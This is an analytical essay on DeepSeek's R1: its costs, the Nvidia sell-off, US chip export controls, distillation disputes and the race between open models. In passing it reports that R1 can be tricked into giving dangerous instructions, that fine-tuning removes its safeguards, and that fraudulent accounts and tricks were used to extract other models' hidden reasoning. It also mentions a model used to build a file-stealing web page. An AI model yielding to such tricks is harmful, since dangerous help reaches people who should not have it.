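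Guo and colleagues rate R1 on its own as moderately safe, about level with the GPT-4o of May 2024. They warn that users can trick it into giving dangerous instructions, that its reasoning makes such instructions more workable, and that further fine-tuning can remove its protections. They report that R1 is much safer when it runs with DeepSeek's risk-control system, but people who download the weights don't have to use that system. DeepSeek published this assessment in September, after R1 had been downloaded nearly eleven million times.

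### Why R1 cost so much less to use than o1

OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, about 27 times the $2.19 DeepSeek charged for R1. The ratio was the same for input tokens, at $15 to $0.55. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Patel tried to separate how much of the gap came from differences in profit margin and how much from the cost of running the models.

He put OpenAI's gross margin on inference above 75%. At 75%, running o1 would cost OpenAI $15 per million output tokens, almost seven times R1's price. Other companies serving DeepSeek's model from the same weights charged five to seven times as much as DeepSeek, and he believed the good ones made a modest profit. (His chart showed prices for V3, which has the same architecture and size as R1.) By his figures, OpenAI's margin explained a factor of four or five in the price gap between o1 and R1, and the rest came from something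 particular to DeepSeek.

Patel credited much of the rest to engineering, above all latent attention, which reduces the memory each user needs. Memory matters more for a reasoning model because it may write tens of thousands of tokens before answering and must keep data on all of them. But he doubted that DeepSeek was making money at $2.19 and pointed out that its parent hedge fund could cover losses.

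A few weeks later, DeepSeek answered that doubt in its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* with figures for one day in late February 2025. It had served V3 and R1 on an average of 1,814 H800s, which cost $87,072 for the day at $2 an hour each. They processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Assigning the entire cost to the output gives 52 cents per million tokens, far below R1's output price of $2.19. At R1's prices, the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027, for a gross margin of about 85%. DeepSeek said its real income was much lower, because it charged less for V3, gave discounts at night and offered the app for free.

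These figures are DeepSeek's own, cover a single day, and leave out research and pay. If they are roughly right, DeepSeek was not selling R1 below the cost of running it, and it had a real advantage over other hosts. Some of that advantage probably came from software it had not yet released, and some from the other services being new. Lambert's team tried several of them in the first weeks and found that most barely worked.

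The figures also cast doubt on Patel's estimate of how much of the 27-fold price gap came from profit. With an 85% margin on R1, DeepSeek's running cost would be about 34 cents per million output tokens. If OpenAI's margin on o1 was 75%, its running cost would be 44 times that. o1 may have been a far larger model, as OpenAI has never published its size. But it seems more likely that OpenAI's margin was well above 75%, because for months nobody else sold anything like o1. In that case, profit explains more of the gap than Patel allowed.

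This also made Lambert's forecast of a price war fairly safe, since OpenAI had plenty of room to cut prices. Its o3-mini, which came out eleven days after R1, cost $4.40 per million output tokens, while o1-mini had cost $12. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3, the successor to o1, by 80% to $8. Prices fell as Lambert predicted, but R1 may not have been the only cause. Patel noted on the podcast that the price of GPT-3-level quality had already fallen about 1,200-fold in three years, and he didn't think DeepSeek was below that trend.

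### The fall in Nvidia's shares

R1 reached the general public through DeepSeek's free app, which showed the model's full chain of thought, while OpenAI showed only a summary of o1's. The app became the most downloaded free app in the United States. In Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize*, Lambert called this arguably the biggest moment of public awareness of AI since ChatGPT. He cautioned that Apple's chart reflects how quickly an app is gaining users, so first place did not mean DeepSeek had more users than ChatGPT.

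Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday 27 January. The company lost close to $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any American company, according to NBC DFW. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which build or run data centres full of Nvidia's chips, each fell by at least 8.7%. Fortune (2025) also reported steep falls at the chipmakers Broadcom and TSMC.

The argument for selling was that Nvidia's biggest customers, a few technology companies spending enormous sums on AI, might decide they needed fewer chips if DeepSeek could build a frontier model for a few million dollars. Lambert called the response reasonable in some ways. But he put much of it down to social contagion, because the app climbed the charts over a weekend, when nobody could trade, and on Monday everybody wanted to sell at once. He added that he knew nothing about financial markets. The timing partly supports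 him, since V3's training cost had already been public for a month.

Patel blamed investors' alarm on a false comparison between DeepSeek's $6 million and the billions that American companies were spending, which also covered research, salaries and serving users. He said that nobody had yet spent more than $1 billion training a publicly available model, and that GPT-4 had cost a couple of hundred million. V3 still looks very cheap beside that, but the gap is much smaller than the one that alarmed investors.

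He also argued that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If each task needs a tenth of the computing, total demand for computing rises only if the lower price leads people to run more than ten times as many tasks. Patel's main precedent was the chip industry, which kept growing for fifty years while chips became steadily cheaper. Amodei reached a similar conclusion, arguing that companies would put any savings into training better models.

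Patel cited as immediate evidence a rise in H100 prices on Amazon's cloud since V3's release and a shortage of the newer H200s. Lambert said his team had struggled to rent even 16 or 32 H100s that week. A few weeks of prices and one team's difficulties are weak evidence. A stronger argument, which doesn't depend on the paradox, is that reasoning models use far more computing per question than ordinary chatbots, so a shift from V3 to R1 would increase demand for chips even if the number of questions stayed the same.

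Chip sales have kept growing since then, contrary to the fears of investors who sold Nvidia's shares. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest AI data centre had the capacity of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that this maximum has doubled every seven months. Spending has risen too. In June 2026, a data insight listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year.

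This growth is weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox than it looks. The 2.5-fold rate began before R1 and is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, and Epoch AI reports no acceleration after R1. The big technology companies might have bought just as many chips without DeepSeek, but efficient models didn't stop them from buying more.

It also doesn't show that selling on 27 January was foolish. Investors that day could not know how much these companies would spend in 2026, and a real chance of lower spending was a good reason to pay less for Nvidia's shares. But they could have known what the $5.6 million covered, because DeepSeek's V3 report had explained it.

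## Export controls and the competition between the United States and China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, largely to slow Chinese AI. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with those restrictions, so DeepSeek's success started an argument about whether the policy had worked. Some people concluded that the controls had failed, while others wanted to tighten them.

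### Four positions on the controls

The original export rules covered only chips that exceeded two limits at once, one on calculating speed and one on the speed of the links between chips. The H800 exceeded only the first, so Nvidia could sell it in China for about a year, and DeepSeek used it to come close to the best American models.

People who think the controls failed add that they pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient and left Chinese chipmakers with less competition from Nvidia. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. He had an obvious interest in selling more chips. In *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) similarly argues to investors that the controls may do more for Huawei and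 Cambricon than subsidies could.

Amodei drew the opposite conclusion. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips, even with efficient training. If China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a while, and they might use it to build better systems and extend their lead. If China could get them, both sides would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. He didn't think DeepSeek's success counted against the controls, because they weren't designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide ten billion.

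Lambert found this goal "very abstract" and proposed a more modest one on the Lex Fridman Podcast, which was to make it harder for Chinese companies to serve AI models at scale. He argued that a focused team can reach the frontier with 2,000 GPUs and that a Chinese company will always be able to find that many. Serving something like ChatGPT might take 100,000, he said, and export controls can make serving at that scale much harder.

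In an Interconnects post of 5 February 2025, Nathan Lambert concluded that export controls should focus almost entirely on computing power and leave model weights alone. He opposed limiting sites such as Hugging Face to the United States, a bill that would have made sharing weights punishable by prison, and heavy penalties for companies whose open models end up in China. Because other countries could afford to train and release such models, he thought these measures would only reduce American influence over which ones people used. He wanted Western governments to fund open research outside the largest companies.

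Patel's view of export controls depended on how soon AI transforms society. Controls cost American companies sales that would help pay for their next chips, and they push China to build its own chip industry. China already builds power plants and heavy industry much faster than the United States. If the transformation takes more than about ten years, he argued, China will catch up in chips and win because of the controls. If it takes five to ten years, the American lead in computing could be decisive. Patel expected the faster change. He also worried that cutting China off would make an attack on Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, more likely, because China would have less to lose.

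Patel's test can't be settled before the 2030s, and Amodei's window runs to the end of 2027. A smaller disagreement, over whether the controls made DeepSeek efficient, can already be judged. Amodei said they were not the main cause of its efficiency. V3's design mostly supports him, since mixture of experts reduces the computation needed on any chip. But DeepSeek wrote much of its communication code specifically to cope with the H800's slow links, so the controls caused some of the engineering that people admired.

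### Training and running models

Lambert used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that spends about ten minutes on a question, to illustrate the cost of running AI. He estimated that each query cost about $1. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 rents three GPUs for ten minutes. (He wrote six, apparently by mistake.) V3's entire training cluster could therefore serve only about 680 such users at once.

He also suggested that export controls might already be having an effect, since DeepSeek had paused new sign-ups after R1's release and its service for developers had widespread problems. These problems are weak evidence that export controls had left DeepSeek without enough chips. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, and its app had gone to the top of the American charts within days, which could overload almost any company's servers. A month later it was serving both models on an average of 1,814 GPUs, fewer than it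 had used to train V3 and a small part of any estimate of its fleet, though it may have needed the other chips for research.

Better evidence came in 2026. After visiting most of the leading Chinese laboratories, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that all of them were desperate for more Nvidia chips and would buy them if they could. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and Lambert and Florian Brand described a service overloaded by demand in *Open models recap*, a podcast. Brand, who had paid for the most expensive plan, found it much slower than GPT. But the laboratories also told Lambert that the shortage limited their progress in training. Experiments need chips too, as Lambert had argued about V3's cost. His division between training, which controls can't stop, and use, which they can limit, was therefore too simple.

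Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives another reason to think that computing power matters for research. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of it, developed the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI saw no reason to expect laboratories with less computing power to find new methods faster.

Chinese chips now handle some of the laboratories' computing. The laboratories praised Huawei's chips for inference, and many had access to them. Brand thought that domestic chips probably supplied a growing share of inference, including the large amount now used in training. He also thought it very likely that the delivery company Meituan had trained its latest LongCat model entirely on Chinese chips, as it claimed.

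The remaining problem is the quantity of chips. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that Huawei's best chips were substantially less capable than Nvidia's and that China might not be able to make enough of them. Chinese production has increased since then, according to Brand. But Patel said on a ChinaTalk podcast in November 2026 that Moonshot still had "a big deficit in compute and deployment", although he considered its researchers about as skilled as those at American laboratories. This is consistent with Amodei's prediction that export controls would greatly widen the gap in the next generation of clusters, though it doesn't show how large the gap is.

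### Where the chips came from

The chips DeepSeek has disclosed appear to have been obtained legally. High-Flyer had its 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the controls existed. Patel said DeepSeek bought the 2,048 H800s in late 2023, and Amodei thought it had probably received its H800s before they were banned in October 2023. Nvidia could still sell the H20, a slower chip, to China when R1 came out.

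The dispute is about H100s, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell in China. SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 of them. Amodei wrote that if DeepSeek owned any, someone must have smuggled them. Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the rules. In June 2025 an unnamed American official alleged to Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to evade the controls.

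Amodei argued that DeepSeek's mixture of chips showed the export controls were working, because without them it would have had only H100s. But until October 2023 a Chinese company could legally buy the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100, so it had little reason to smuggle chips.

Companies could also avoid the controls without moving any chips, by renting them abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company could rent time on advanced Nvidia chips it couldn't legally buy. Lambert treats this as much the same as smuggling. In July 2026 he said such access had "massively increased" over the previous six to nine months.

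SemiAnalysis has since estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. An H100 uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, so that would power about a million of them, which would cost $30 billion at $30,000 each. Newer chips use more power, so there would be fewer of them, but they also cost more. If the estimate is right and most of the chips arrived illegally, Amodei badly underestimated how many chips smugglers could bring in.

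American policy has changed direction several times. The Trump administration stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounts. By December 2026, the position was as follows:

- **Sales to China:** Nvidia has stopped selling AI chips there even though the US government had approved sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).
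- **Data centres abroad:** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported the rule on 16 November.
- **Remote access:** The same rule, which AIAIAI.FYI dates to 19 November, treats remote use of powerful chips as an export. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. Shipments already on their way may finish by 21 December 2026.

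The rule came days after Huang resigned from Nvidia over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that buys from Nvidia. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) described a wider debate over whether the United States was doing enough to keep chips from China.

SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. It also expected that Chinese laboratories might train their models at home and run them overseas, presumably because the rule restricts only large blocks of rented chips. If so, the rule would have the least effect on the use of AI, which Lambert considered the most practical target.

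### Whether DeepSeek copied American models

After R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training it on the reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI hid that reasoning from users, so DeepSeek would have had to use a trick to extract it. DeepSeek told Nature's reviewers that R1 had not learned from examples of that reasoning, though V3's training data would have included whatever AI-written text was already on the web. The published method partly supports this denial, since R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples. But nobody outside DeepSeek can inspect the data behind V3.

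In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek had used third-party routers to disguise its access to OpenAI's models. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek.

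In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's share of the exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. At his estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, that share is 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. Ai2 used 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of Olmo 3.

Even a small amount of data can matter, though, as DeepSeek's cold start for R1 used only a few thousand examples and greatly changed how the model wrote. Anthropic also could count only the accounts it had found. Lambert's view that the other two companies' 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model is better supported. None of these figures shows that V3 or R1 depended on Claude.

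His larger argument is that distillation is standard practice. In *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, May 2026), he cited Elon Musk's testimony that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese ones, and Ai2's Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed models, which gave Lambert a personal stake in keeping the practice respectable. He wanted American companies to be able to stop the use of fake identities and tricks that extract hidden reasoning, but he wanted people to call this abuse, not distillation. He feared that Congress would otherwise make Chinese open-weight models legally risky to use, which would hurt American academics and small companies most.

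How much distillation helps is harder to establish. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, published on 17 February 2026, Lambert wrote that it probably explained "a large portion" of how open models kept up. About a week later, responding to Anthropic, he said he wouldn't call it a crucial factor. These statements are hard to reconcile, though in both he expected distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grew.

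In reinforcement learning, a model improves through its own attempts, often tens of millions of them, and another model's answers can't replace those. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, argued that distillation had become more important because Chinese laboratories used the best American models to grade their own models' attempts. Lambert replied that this would be too slow and expensive at such a scale. Anthropic did report that DeepSeek had used Claude for grading, but in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thought the numbers suggested a small experiment.

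He believes distillation still helps a laboratory enter a new field, such as research-level physics, by providing the first examples. Even there, the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Researchers built the leading open collection of reasoning examples with QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small Chinese model, and have struggled to do better with newer ones. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that losing access to American models wouldn't slow Chinese progress much.

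The need to distil may vary between companies. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, independent laboratories distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from their parent companies' other businesses.

### Lambert's forecasts for open models

In February 2025 Lambert expected open models to fall further behind as training became more expensive. He wrote that DeepSeek had reached the frontier once in the two years since ChatGPT, and that this wouldn't happen regularly without new incentives.

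By July he was more worried about who made the open models. In his Interconnects post on the American DeepSeek Project, he wanted a fully open American model so that researchers would build on American or Western technology again and people would have an alternative to products that depend on a few companies' closed models. He thought it very unlikely that Chinese models would soon plant weaknesses in the code they write, but pointed out that nobody could ever prove they didn't. Fine-tuning couldn't remove that doubt, so someone would have to train a new model from scratch.

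Lambert's forecast of a growing gap turned out wrong. That November, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that many Chinese companies had caught up with the best open models in only six months. In February 2026 he said the gap between open and closed models was holding steady at about six months, and admitted that he had expected a larger one. By July he thought it might be shrinking.

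In February he had called it misleading to say that Chinese laboratories were substantially more efficient than Western ones, but in July he was "coming around" to the view that they got more from their money, perhaps because salaries and computing cost less or because following is cheaper than leading. He and Brand also thought the Chinese laboratories now had much more computing power, partly from smuggled and overseas chips. If that is right, some of his error came from overestimating how well the controls would work.

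In April 2026, Lambert still expected the American closed laboratories to pull ahead (Interconnects, *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, 2026). He argued that benchmarks make open models look better than they are and that closed laboratories learn more from people using their products at work. He predicted that Chinese laboratories could run short of money as early as late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. It is too early to judge that prediction. In December, Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, estimated that the best Chinese open models were four to six months behind the frontier and American ones usually eight or nine. They measured the gap as the time since the release of the closed model that the open model had most recently overtaken.

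Chinese open models are popular in the United States because they are good. This complicates any policy based on chips, because an American company can download a Chinese model and run it on American GPUs. In May 2026 Lambert noted in Interconnects that Congress was scrutinising American companies that build on Chinese models. By July he thought Washington was looking for ways to restrict the best Chinese models, probably by threatening legal action without a formal ban. According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive has said that customers want a good open model and worry about depending on China.

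Lambert still opposed a ban, partly because of what happened when Hugging Face tried to analyse an attack on its systems in July 2026. According to Brand, safety restrictions prevented the American models from helping, so the company used GLM, a Chinese open model.

The risks have also grown since Lambert wrote that only measurable harm would justify restricting open weights. In October 2026 he judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of hacking ability that led Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos that April. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. More than a month after the model's release, Lambert saw little public evidence of serious damage. He largely stood by his claim that an open model of this kind would have been "fine" in April, but said he was nervous about it and should have defined "fine". By December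 he thought the United States might cut off Chinese models after a single cyberattack.

American alternatives have improved. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, came out on 1 December and was only six months behind the frontier by Lambert's measure. But its licence includes revenue-sharing terms and restrictions on use, so Ergo is far from the fully open model he had called for. He also expected Nvidia's funding for open models to end without Huang. His two-year deadline for an American DeepSeek expires in July 2027.
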